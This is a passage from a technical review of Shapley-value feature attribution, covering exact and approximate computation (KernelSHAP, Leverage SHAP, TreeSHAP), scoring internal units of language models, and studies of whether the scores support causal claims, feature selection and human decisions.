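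The same trick works for logistic regression. Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no features and weights between -10 and 10, which we round to two decimals. There are about a billion possible inputs but at most about 30,000 possible weighted sums, so we can compute the expected output, and hence the scores, on an ordinary computer. The scores are exact for the rounded model, whose predictions usually differ little from those of the original.

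### Other weights for the coalitions

Barceló and colleagues consider all scores whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition, again with independent features. The tilting argument still applies, so we can compute any such score from 2n expected values. If the empty coalition has a positive weight, we can also recover the expected value from the scores. With such weights, the scores can therefore be computed in polynomial time for the same classes of models as the Shapley value, so changing the weights in this way doesn't avoid the hardness.

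The Banzhaf index can still save work because, with its equal weights, it needs only two expected values for each feature. We let every other feature keep its value in x with probability 1/2 and otherwise draw it at random. The score is the expected output when the feature of interest keeps its value in x, minus the expected output when it is drawn at random. For "x₁ and x₂", x₂ is then 1 with probability 3/4. The expected output is 3/4 if x₁ is 1 and 3/8 if x₁ is random, so the score is 3/8. Independent coin tosses produce the Banzhaf weights but can't produce the Shapley weights, so this shortcut doesn't work for Shapley scores.

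Counting only a feature's contribution when it is added last gives a score that is easy to compute for every model. All the other features then have their actual values, so we run the model once for each possible value of that feature. However, two features that can replace each other may both get a score of 0, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example "1 OR 1".

Interaction scores are not much harder to compute than ordinary ones. For a group of m features in a model with n features, Barceló and colleagues need (n − m + 1)(m + 1) expected values, which is 87 for a pair when n = 30. Scoring every group can still take a lot of computation because there are so many groups.

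### What hardness implies for a given model

These theorems cover whole classes of models, so a particular model may be easy even when exact scores are hard to compute for its class. Hardness means only that, assuming the usual conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm works for every model in the class. For example, a logistic regression with equal weights is easy to average because its output depends only on how many features equal one. A network with 15 features has only 32,768 coalitions, so we can compute its baseline scores by running it on all of them. Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow in practice if the polynomial's degree is high or the model is very large.

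Shapley scores that are hard to compute exactly can still have good approximations. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the features are independent, we can estimate a feature's score by adding features in random order, with random values for those not yet added, and averaging how much the output changes when that feature is added. By a standard bound, about 74,000 samples are enough to bring the error below 0.01 with 95% probability, however many features there are.

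This guarantee limits the absolute error, which isn't much use if the true score is 0.0001. Arenas and colleagues consider formulas such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)", in which each term joins at most two features and none is negated. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the error of every score for these formulas below a small percentage of its true value. Such an algorithm does exist for the share of inputs that make the formula true, so the equivalence between scores and expected values doesn't extend to this kind of approximation. One reason is that scores are built from differences. If two quantities are 0.500 and 0.499, errors of 1% in each can add up to about ten times the difference between them.

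Ranking the features without computing their scores does not avoid the difficulty. Arenas and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one that occasionally errs, can always decide which of two features has the higher score in an OR of ANDs without negations. Sampling can distinguish scores that are clearly different, so the hard cases must be those where the two scores are very close.

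## Estimating scores for large models and language models

When there is no shortcut to exact Shapley scores, we can estimate them from a sample of coalitions. Running a large model takes nearly all the computing time, so researchers compare estimators by how many queries (evaluations of v(S)) they make. A query takes one run of the model in the baseline version, but can take one run for every background row in the marginal version.

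### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling adds the n features one at a time in random order and averages each feature's contribution over many orders. The first order takes n + 1 queries. Each later order takes n − 1, since the empty and full coalitions are the same in every order.

The estimates are correct on average. Their standard error is σ/√m, where m is the number of sampled orders and σ is the standard deviation of what the feature adds across all orders. In the three-player game from the first section, player 1 adds 4 in half of the orders and 6 in the other half, so σ is 1. The standard error is 0.1 with 100 sampled orders and 0.05 with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and one more correct decimal takes a hundred times as many.

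In a single order, each v(S) helps to estimate the scores of at most two features, the one just added and the one added next. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) discusses maximum sample reuse, which uses every v(S) for all n features. For each feature, it compares the weighted values of coalitions that contain the feature with those of coalitions that do not. However, the noise depends on the size of v(S) itself. If all predictions lie between 99 and 101, no feature can add more than 2, but values near 100 determine the size of the noise.

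### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the best-known general-purpose estimator, uses the regression described earlier, in which the Shapley values are the best additive approximation to v. A coalition of t features has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, t) × t × (n − t)].

In the three-player game, every coalition of one or two players has a weight of 1/3. The Shapley values are 5, 3 and 0. Adding up the values of a coalition's members gives v for {3} and {1, 2}, and differs from v by 1 for the other four coalitions. No other scores that add up to 8 give a smaller sum of squared errors.

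KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of coalitions, so each query helps estimate all the scores. The version in the SHAP library draws coalitions in complementary pairs. Suppose we draw {1} and {2, 3}. Player 1 adds 4 when he arrives first and 8 − 2 = 6 when he arrives last. The regression on these two coalitions gives him the average, 5, which is already his exact score.

### Estimators with guarantees

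KernelSHAP usually samples coalitions in proportion to their weights, which is a rule of thumb. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead sample in proportion to leverage scores, which measure how much a single row of data can influence a regression. They prove that a coalition of t out of n features has a leverage score of 1/C(n, t), so their method, Leverage SHAP, draws every coalition size equally often. With ten features, it draws each size 11% of the time, while KernelSHAP draws single features 20% of the time and coalitions of five 7% of the time.

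Musco and Witter prove that, with high probability, a number of queries proportional to n log n + n/ε is enough to bring the regression's sum of squares within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum. The relative squared error of the scores is then at most ε × γ, where γ measures how badly the exact Shapley values predict v(S) and is 0 for a model without interactions. The guarantee is therefore weakest for models with strong interactions, for which single scores are also the least informative. Musco and Witter note that Tyler Chen and co-authors proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too in 2025.

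Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on boosted-tree models for eight data sets, with 10n queries for each explanation. Its squared error was on average about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. On the data set with the largest errors, the relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP, whose overall error was therefore still about 12% of the size of the scores. Drawing coalitions in pairs reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more, so it mattered more than the new sampling probabilities.

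Witter and colleagues combine regression with maximum sample reuse. They first fit a simpler function f to the sampled values of v, and then use additivity:

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f).

The method uses an f whose Shapley values can be computed exactly, such as a set of decision trees, and estimates only the second term by sampling. The noise now depends on how far f is from v. To avoid bias, the method fits f on nine tenths of the sample, estimates the correction on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until each tenth has been used once for the correction. Critics of Shapley scores have questioned whether explanations should have to satisfy additivity, but additivity is very useful for computing the scores.

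The table shows the average relative squared error over eight data sets, with 40n queries:

| Estimator | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Regression-adjusted, linear f | 0.00054 |
| Regression-adjusted, trees as f | 0.00014 |

The squared error with trees is 11 times smaller than with permutation sampling. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, permutation sampling would need about 11 times as many queries to reach the same error.

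For data sets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which may favour a method that fits trees. But the method also did well on the Adult census data, where it explained a neural network with about a thirtieth of Leverage SHAP's error. It was slightly worse than Leverage SHAP on one data set, and does worse than KernelSHAP when there are too few queries to fit the trees well.

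*PolySHAP* (2026) also goes beyond a linear fit by adding terms for selected groups of features to KernelSHAP's regression. In the three-player game, one extra term for players 1 and 2 makes the fit exact, and the Shapley values can be computed from it. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so the analyst has to choose which to include.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes scores for decision trees and sums of trees without sampling coalitions. Its marginal form starts from a single background row b. Shapley values are additive, so we can score each leaf separately and add the results. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains the algorithm this way, as a sum over the paths from the root to the leaves.

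Consider a leaf with value w. Some features on the path to it may pass their tests only with their values in x, and others only with their values in b. Let there be p features of the first kind and r of the second. The mixed input reaches the leaf only if all p features are present and all r are absent. In random order, the Shapley formula gives

w × (p − 1)! r! / (p + r)! to each of the p features,

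−w × p! (r − 1)! / (p + r)! to each of the r features.

If w is 12, p is 2 and r is 1, the first two features get 2 each and the third gets −4. Features that pass with either value get 0. If a feature passes with neither value, no coalition reaches the leaf.

The marginal form repeats this for every leaf and background row. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) gives a running time proportional to trees × rows × leaves. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each, this is 3.2 million steps with 100 background rows and 320 million with 10,000. Using fewer rows makes the scores less accurate, and Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows.

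*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by processing the background rows once and storing the results in the tree. To explain 10,000 cases with 10,000 background rows, marginal TreeSHAP processes 100 million pairs, while this method processes 20,000 rows, though each row takes more computation, especially in deep trees.

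### Path-dependent scores

The other form of TreeSHAP needs no background rows. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes it, the algorithm follows x's branch at a split on a present feature. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it. This takes about trees × leaves × depth² steps, or 1.2 million for the same 500 trees if their depth is 6.

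The trouble is that these shares depend on where the split is in the tree. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 80% of cases. The model outputs 1 if both are 1, and otherwise 0. One tree splits on x₁ first and another splits on x₂ first, but they compute the same function. For the input (1, 1), we get:

| Version | v(neither) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
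|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first tree, knowing x₁ takes us to a node where 80% of the training cases have x₂ = 1, so v(x₁) equals the conditional value. If we know only x₂, the split on x₁ comes first and sends half of the weight each way, even though x₂ = 1 makes x₁ = 1 more likely, so v(x₂) equals the marginal value. The path-dependent scores therefore mix conditional and marginal values, and the order of the splits determines which feature gets which.

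More data would not help, because the shares in the example are already exact. Liu and colleagues prove that path-dependent scores can differ between trees with identical predictions and need not approach the marginal scores as the data grow. Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent scores need not approach the conditional scores either. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the "path dependency problem" and attributes it to an implicit assumption that the features used in splits are independent of the other features.

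Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function and fit the data almost equally well by the usual training criterion, but whose top-ranked features under path-dependent scores differ for a non-negligible part of the data. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and with path-dependent scores the stated reason could depend on the order of the splits. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP library's tree explainer had switched to the marginal version, but Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular tree packages, use the path-dependent one.

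### Players in a neural network

Exact Shapley values can rarely be computed quickly for neural networks, and the choice of players is also less obvious. In a text model, the players can be tokens (the pieces a model divides text into), words or longer spans. In an image model, they can be pixels or patches. Researchers also apply Shapley scores inside the network, where the players can be neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) or learned features.

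The choice of players affects the scores. Suppose a classifier's output changes only if a review contains both "not" and "heartwarming". If the players are words, each gets half of the effect. If the players are tokens and the model splits "heartwarming" into "heart" and "warming", all three tokens are needed and each gets a third, so the share of "not" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the text and the model are the same.

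We also have to decide what it means for a player to be absent:

- Deletion shortens the text and moves the remaining words closer together. This can change the grammar as well as the content.
- A mask or padding token keeps the length the same. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, use a mask token, and Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use padding for text and the average pixel strength for images. A model trained to guess masked words may infer the missing word from its neighbours, while a model that has never seen the token may react to it unpredictably.
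- Replacement text keeps the sentence natural but adds content of its own. In the earlier example by Chen and Guo, "financial statement" replaces "earnings", while "strong" simply disappears, so one explanation can combine two kinds of absence.

We can treat an internal unit as absent by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another, randomly chosen input. Suppose the output is the square of a unit's activation, which is 0 or 2 equally often in the data and is 2 on this input, so the output is 4. The output falls to 0 if we set the activation to zero, to 1 if we set it to the average, and to 2 on average if we use values from random inputs. The unit's score, which is the drop in output, is therefore 4, 3 or 2, depending on the definition of absent.

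Defining the Shapley game for a language model also requires turning the model's output into a number. For a classifier, this can be the probability of the predicted class, and for a written answer, it can be the log-probability of that answer. As with log-odds in logistic regression, the choice of scale affects the scores.

### Two redundant units

Researchers who study the inside of networks usually test one unit at a time. In ablation, they remove a unit's activation and record the change in the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy a unit's activation from one run into the other.

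Suppose units A and B detect the same thing, and either is enough to bring the output from 0 to 1. As with "1 OR 1" in the earlier section, ablating either unit alone changes nothing, but ablating both brings the output to 0. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two orders in which the units can be added. A adds 1 if it comes first, when B is absent, and 0 if it comes second. The same is true of B, so each unit gets 1/2.

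Patching can detect the redundancy if we do it in the other direction. We start from a run in which both units are off and restore A alone, which brings the output to 1. With two units, the Shapley value is the average of the removal and restoration effects:

| Circuit | Effect of removing A alone | Effect of restoring A alone | Shapley score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
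| Both units are needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each unit adds 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value finds units that single ablations miss, but it can't distinguish these three circuits. The two patching experiments can, and they take only four queries for a pair of units. Shapley scores are also harder to notice in larger groups, because each of ten redundant units scores only 1/10.

The scores also depend on whether the remaining units can react to an ablation. Suppose B is a backup that switches on only when A is off, and A is on for this input. If B can recompute its activation after we ablate A, it takes over, so the game is the same as before and each unit gets 1/2. If we freeze B at its recorded value of 0, ablating A brings the output to 0, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. The first set of scores describes what the network can do, and the second which units carried the signal on this input.

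### Sparse interactions in language models

To tell the three circuits apart, we need a score for the pair as well. With many players there are too many groups to score them all, but perhaps only a few matter. *SPEX* (2025) uses this idea to explain language models. It represents the game as a Fourier expansion,

v(S) = the sum, over all groups T, of F(T) × (−1)^(number of players in both S and T).

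In all three circuits, F is −1/4 for A and −1/4 for B. For the pair, it is −1/4 if either unit is enough, +1/4 if both are needed, and 0 if their effects add. We can calculate Shapley values from these coefficients:

φᵢ = −2 × the sum, over all groups T of odd size that contain i, of F(T) / |T|.

Groups of even size do not appear in this formula, which is why the Shapley values of the three circuits are the same.

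A common way to measure an explanation's fidelity is to check how well it predicts v(S) for random coalitions. The coefficients for single units alone explain two thirds of the variance in the first two circuits and all of it in the third. Adding the coefficient for the pair raises the share to 100% in the first two.

A game with n players has 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients. If only a few of them are large, a sparse Fourier transform can find them from a small number of well-chosen coalitions. SPEX heavily modifies an earlier method, which failed on all the language-model problems it was tried on, and leaves the theoretical analysis to future work. Small errors in v(S) stay small in the Fourier coefficients, but they can grow if we instead describe the game by terms that apply only when all members of a group are present.

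*ProxySPEX* (2025) states that an earlier framework for interaction scores does not scale past about 20 features, while SPEX handles about 1,000. The ProxySPEX method fits boosted trees to the sampled values of v and then extracts the largest Fourier coefficients from the trees. According to Witter and colleagues, it estimates Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP with up to about 5n queries (about 5,000 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens), but less accurately with larger budgets. It keeps only the largest terms, so more queries do not remove all of its error.

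### Long inputs

We can also save queries by assuming that only nearby words interact. Chen and colleagues use the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" has little effect alone, but it matters a lot next to "heartwarming". Their L-Shapley score uses only coalitions of words within k positions of the word being scored, which takes 2²ᵏ × n queries for a text of n words. For 200 words, this is 3,200 queries when k = 2 and 51,200 when k = 4. C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs of words, so the number of queries grows as k² × n.

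They prove that the error is small if distant words add almost no information about a word once we know its neighbours and the model's output. This assumption may be reasonable for short reviews, but not for a prompt whose first sentence changes the meaning of everything after it. Images are also harder, since a pixel or patch has neighbours in two dimensions. L-Shapley on a grid takes 2^(4k²) × n queries, so an image of 196 patches needs about 3,100 queries for k = 1 but nearly 13 million for k = 2.

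The table compares the costs, with times that assume a tenth of a second per query. The regression methods are KernelSHAP and its successors.

| Method | Queries | 20 players | 1,000 players | 100,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 2ⁿ | 29 hours | impossible | impossible |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | about 100n | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Regression, 10 queries per player | 10n | 20 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
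| L-Shapley, k = 2 | 16n | 32 seconds | 27 minutes | 44 hours |

The last column is too optimistic, because a query with 100,000 tokens takes much longer than one with 20. On these assumptions, trying every coalition is practical only up to about 20 players. Permutation sampling and regression are practical up to about 1,000 players, or a few thousand if many queries can run at once. The largest scale reported for SPEX is about the same. L-Shapley's computation grows no faster than regression's, but for long prompts its assumption about distant words is likely to fail before the computation becomes impractical.

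For longer inputs, the simplest solution is to use sentences or paragraphs as players. If a 100,000-token prompt is divided into 200 passages, the regression needs only 2,000 queries at 10 per player, but the scores no longer show which words mattered within a passage. It is also uncertain how accurate 10 queries per player would be for language models, because the tests of Leverage SHAP used tree models of tabular data.

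Explaining some systems takes many queries even for short texts. Wang and Jia study a defence against harmful prompts that queries a model on many random subsets of the words and takes the majority answer. If each majority vote takes 1,000 queries and an explanation needs 1,000 majority votes, explaining one prompt takes a million queries. Their method reuses the answers the defence has already collected. A word's score is the probability that a subset containing it gives the final answer, divided by the number of words. This adds only about 0.03 seconds and ranks the words consistently with the Shapley value, but it violates the dummy axiom. In a ten-word prompt where every subset gives the same answer, each word scores 1/10, although none of them affects the result.

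### Scores for internal components

Networks have far more internal units than most prompts have tokens. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as learned features that are easier to interpret, have found tens of thousands of features in large language models. At 10 queries per player, scoring 30,000 features would take 300,000 queries for a single input.

The definition of absence can reduce this number. If absent means zero, a feature that is inactive on the current input has the same value whether it is present or absent, so it is a dummy and we can leave it out. If absent means the average activation, the inactive features become players too.

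*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to such features in a sentiment task on the SST-2 data set. It compares the rankings from SHAP and two gradient-based methods with the effects of ablating features and of steering (changing a feature's activation to influence the output). This test is useful, but ablation is an imperfect standard. If two features are redundant, SHAP could correctly give each half of the credit even though ablating either one alone has no effect. Ablating pairs of features would help distinguish such cases from errors in the scores.

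The same difficulty affects studies that combine several methods. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) treats a layer's activations as the players and uses six methods, including two related to SHAP and an ablation method that by default removes each neuron separately. When these methods disagree about a neuron, it may be because they measure different quantities.

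Gradient methods need much less computation for internal units, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. Integrated gradients is the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value, so it is a natural substitute. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at a single point is simpler but can miss nonlinear effects.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares these methods on attention heads and the blocks between them, using about 2,000 backward passes for each method. Its measure, CPR, is higher when the model performs better with only the highest-ranked components kept. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while the simpler method scored 0.14 on each. With a Qwen model completing sentences with the right name, integrated gradients scored 1.46 and the simpler method 0.65. But with a Llama model answering easy science questions, the simpler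 method scored slightly higher, at 1.18 to 1.12.

Node Pruning, which directly learns which components to keep, reached 1.71 on the science questions but only 1.37 on the sentences. It is suited to finding a small part of the model that can do the task. It does not divide credit among the components, so it can keep one of two redundant units and drop the other.

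## Whether the scores support the conclusions drawn from them

A hospital might have exact Shapley scores for a model that predicts complications after surgery. The Shapley axioms don't guarantee that changing a high-scoring measurement would change the prediction, that staff can stop collecting a low-scoring one, or that the high-scoring measurements cause complications. They also don't guarantee that doctors will make better decisions when they see the scores. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

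### Predicting the effect of a change

A loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may infer that a higher income would raise the model's estimate further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences are unreliable for flexible models. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, another name for efficiency: the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline.
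- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients are their main examples. (The conditional version is generally not linear in this sense when features are correlated, but the example below applies to it too.)

The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second requirement.

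The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The model's behaviour near x determines the output at x but not the average. We can therefore leave the model unchanged near x and alter it elsewhere to produce any score we like.

For example, here are four invented models that predict bike rentals from temperature alone. We explain each model's prediction for a 25-degree day, using a 10-degree day as the reference.

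| Model | Output at 10 degrees | Output at 25 degrees | Score of temperature | Effect of one more degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | +100 | +10 |
| B | 100 | 200 | +100 | −10 |
| C | 300 | 200 | −100 | +10 |
| D | 300 | 200 | −100 | −10 |

Someone who sees only a score of +100 can't tell model A from model B. If she answers "falling" with probability h, she is right about B with probability h and about A with probability 1 − h, so her two success rates add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. The theorem extends this to any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. No rule for reading the scores has worst-case success rates that add up to more than 1, and in this sense the scores are no better than guessing.

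The models people actually train might be better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. Take the functions ax² − x, where a has a standard normal distribution, and explain the input x = 1 with a baseline of mean 0 and variance 3/4. The score is a/4 − 1 and the slope at x is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. (The printed result gives a rate of at least 25% without restricting the baseline's mean, but it needs such a restriction. With a single reference at 0.9, the signs differ less than 1% of the time.)

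They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten neural networks for each. To find out how an output depended on a feature, they shifted the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network again. They tried to infer from the scores whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. With SHAP and integrated gradients, the answers were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

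The test of direction seems too strict, because it assumed that a high score means raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, the score βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) is also positive when the coefficient is negative and the value is below average. The scores would therefore often fail the test even for linear models, although dividing them by xᵢ − E[Xᵢ] would give the exact slope. This may also explain why integrated gradients did better when the reference bᵢ was each feature's minimum, since xᵢ − bᵢ is then never negative. The experiment is good evidence against reading the sign of a score as a direction, but weaker evidence that the scores are uninformative. The image results are even weaker evidence about SHAP, because the questions were about single pixels while the software scored blocks of pixels.

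Defenders can also reply that Shapley scores measure something different. For models A and B, the score of +100 is exactly how much the prediction would fall if the temperature dropped to the reference value of 10 degrees. Scores can be interpreted this way in any model without interactions if we use a single reference. With interactions, even this interpretation fails, as we saw with x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

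Anyone who can run the model can avoid the problem by changing the feature and checking the output. Suppose we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%, and we know that the output never changes by more than the feature does. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such a feature by running the model on five random values in this range, with no false alarms. Testing ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 runs to detect an effect more than 90% of the time.

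### Dropping features with low scores

Ruishan Liu and co-authors used Shapley values in 2021 to assess the eligibility criteria of cancer trials. They took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues object that a value close to zero doesn't imply this. In the earlier function x₁x₂ − 0.5x₁, for example, x₁ scored 0 at (1, 1) because its effects when added first and when added second cancelled, although setting it to 0 changed the output.

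Global scores don't show which features we can drop either. The ideal set to keep is the Markov boundary of the outcome, the smallest set of features that makes the others uninformative. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) compares this set with Shapley shares of a model's accuracy. The paper assumes that the data come from a causal graph and that every independence in the data follows from the graph. The Markov boundary then consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

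In their main example, A, B and C are independent causes of both the outcome T and another feature S:

T = A + B + C + noise,
S = A + B + C + separate noise.

The causes and the noise terms all have the same variance. The table shows how much S and A add to R² on average at each position of entry. B and C have the same figures as A.

| Position of entry | S adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.563 | 0.250 |
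| Second | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Last | 0 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | 0.255 | 0.165 |

S has the highest score because it summarises the three causes, which makes it valuable when some of them are missing. But it is also the only feature we can drop without losing accuracy. Dropping A lowers R² from 0.75 to 0.625. An analyst who keeps the three features with the highest scores would needlessly lose this accuracy by dropping one of the causes instead of S.

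A redundant feature can even get a higher score than all the useful ones combined. In a second example, a feature C largely determines two others, A and B, and the outcome is usually 1 if A and B agree and 0 if they differ. With A and B, a model predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, and adding C doesn't help. But with C alone it is correct 82% of the time, while with A or B alone it does hardly better than chance. C therefore gets a score of 0.22, compared with 0.09 each for A and B.

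The individual gains are more informative than their average. Ma and Tourani prove that a feature is a direct cause or direct effect of the outcome if and only if it adds something to every coalition, so the single zero in the table is enough to show that S is neither. *MinShap* (2026) builds on a similar idea and replaces the Shapley average with the minimum gain. In the first example, the minimum is 0 for S and 1/48 for each cause, so it identifies the redundant feature.

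The minimum can miss a feature that is useful only in combination with others. In the earlier diabetes example, breakfast alone did not help predict the disease, so its smallest gain is 0, even though it improved predictions based on glucose. MinShap relies on a condition called null monotonicity, which has to rule out such cases.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use toy examples in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) to argue that the Shapley axioms can conflict with the goal of feature selection. For instance, the symmetry axiom requires equal scores for two copies of a feature, although a good selection keeps only one.

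Ma and Tourani acknowledge that their examples prove only that such failures are possible, not how common they are. In the experiments by Covert and colleagues described earlier, the total SAGE score of a set of features correlated strongly with model performance on four of five data sets. So a ranking can be a reasonable way to shorten a long list of features, as long as the analyst checks what is lost by dropping the rest.

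### Reading scores as causes

S also predicts the outcome without causing it. For example, S and T could be ice cream sales and drownings, which both rise with the heat, the holidays and the number of people at the beach. If someone changed S without changing A, B or C, T would stay the same.

Suppose that B and C are missing from the data, so the model can use only A and S. The best prediction of T is then

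A/3 + 2S/3.

The averages are all 0, so for a case with A = 3 and S = 6 the marginal scores are 1 for A and 4 for S. But setting A to 3 instead of 0 would raise T by 3, and setting S to 6 would not change T. The scores therefore overstate the importance of S as a cause and understate that of A. They still describe the model correctly. The model relies on S because S contains information about B and C, and any accurate model trained on these two features would do the same, even with more data.

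Recording B and C would solve the problem. The best prediction is then A + B + C, so S gets a marginal score of 0 and the other features' scores match their effects on T. The theorem by Cheng and colleagues described earlier covers this case. It requires, among other things, that the data include all the relevant variables. Cheng and colleagues point out that the analyst doesn't need to know the whole causal graph, only that none of the features is an effect of the outcome, which is often obvious to an expert. For example, a biologist may know that genes affect a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

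When some direct causes are hidden, Cheng and colleagues consider a causal reading impossible if a hidden cause has no observed cause or effect among the features. Otherwise, changing a feature in the model still has a non-zero average effect if the feature is a direct cause or stands in for a hidden one. Changing some other features may also have such an effect, and they count these features as false positives. Testing whether each feature is independent of the outcome removes two of the three kinds of false positive.

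However, they don't count S as a false positive in a case like ours, because it stands in for B and C. This makes sense for an expert who wants to know whether the model has picked up the right mechanism. But S is still a false positive for someone who wants to prevent drownings, because restricting ice cream sales wouldn't prevent any.

These conditions concern direct causes only. To credit a feature for its effects through other features, we need one of the methods that assume a causal graph.

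### Decisions made with the scores

Most people who look at Shapley scores want help with a decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of whether the scores provide it. Most of the team work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five data sets and decided whether each was risky, completing 3,735 reviews in total. They saw the model's risk score either alone or with an explanation based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value. Each explanation consisted of a bar chart and short written reasons, and only the content changed from version to version.

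None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its performance justifies. The company setting makes the result more credible, since a vendor has little reason to want its explanations to fail.

The study can't rule out a small benefit. If the reviews were spread evenly, each of the nine conditions had about 415 reviews. At around 70% accuracy, a simple comparison between two conditions would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The statistical model adjusts for case difficulty and analyst experience, which should narrow that margin somewhat, but the study could still have missed a gain of two or three points.

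The study also tested whether common measures of explanation quality predict how useful an explanation is to people. One measure is how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed in order of their scores. Another is whether a few features receive most of the credit, which should make an explanation easier to read. Neither predicted well how clear people found the explanations or how much the explanations helped them make decisions. A method that does well on these measures may therefore be no better for its users.

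*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed. It cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not the system was right.

Even when decisions improve, the scores may not be the reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an older experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts with the help of an AI system. Some participants saw the words that LIME scored as important, some saw two similar texts, and some saw randomly highlighted words. All three groups did reliably better than people without an explanation. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Without the random-highlight group, one would naturally have credited LIME's scores with the whole improvement.

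### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often rank features differently. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from their eight versions and found that the versions fell into groups with similar rankings. For example, scores with an all-zero reference did not agree well with scores that draw the absent features from the data. They estimated all the versions in the same way, by training a neural network to predict the scores, and the estimates were close to those of a long KernelSHAP run, so the differences came mainly from how the versions were defined.

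Two methods can differ in this way and both be correct. On the 7-degree day in the bike-rental example, the temperature's scores of −130 and −50 were both correct, each for a different reference. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind such differences. But if two programs give different scores for the same model, input and definition, at least one score is wrong.

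Rankings can also differ because several equally accurate models use the features differently. Suppose two features are strongly correlated and equally important. One trained model may rely more on the first, and another may rely more on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it matches the model it explains.
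- Stable: it stays the same from one equally good model to another.
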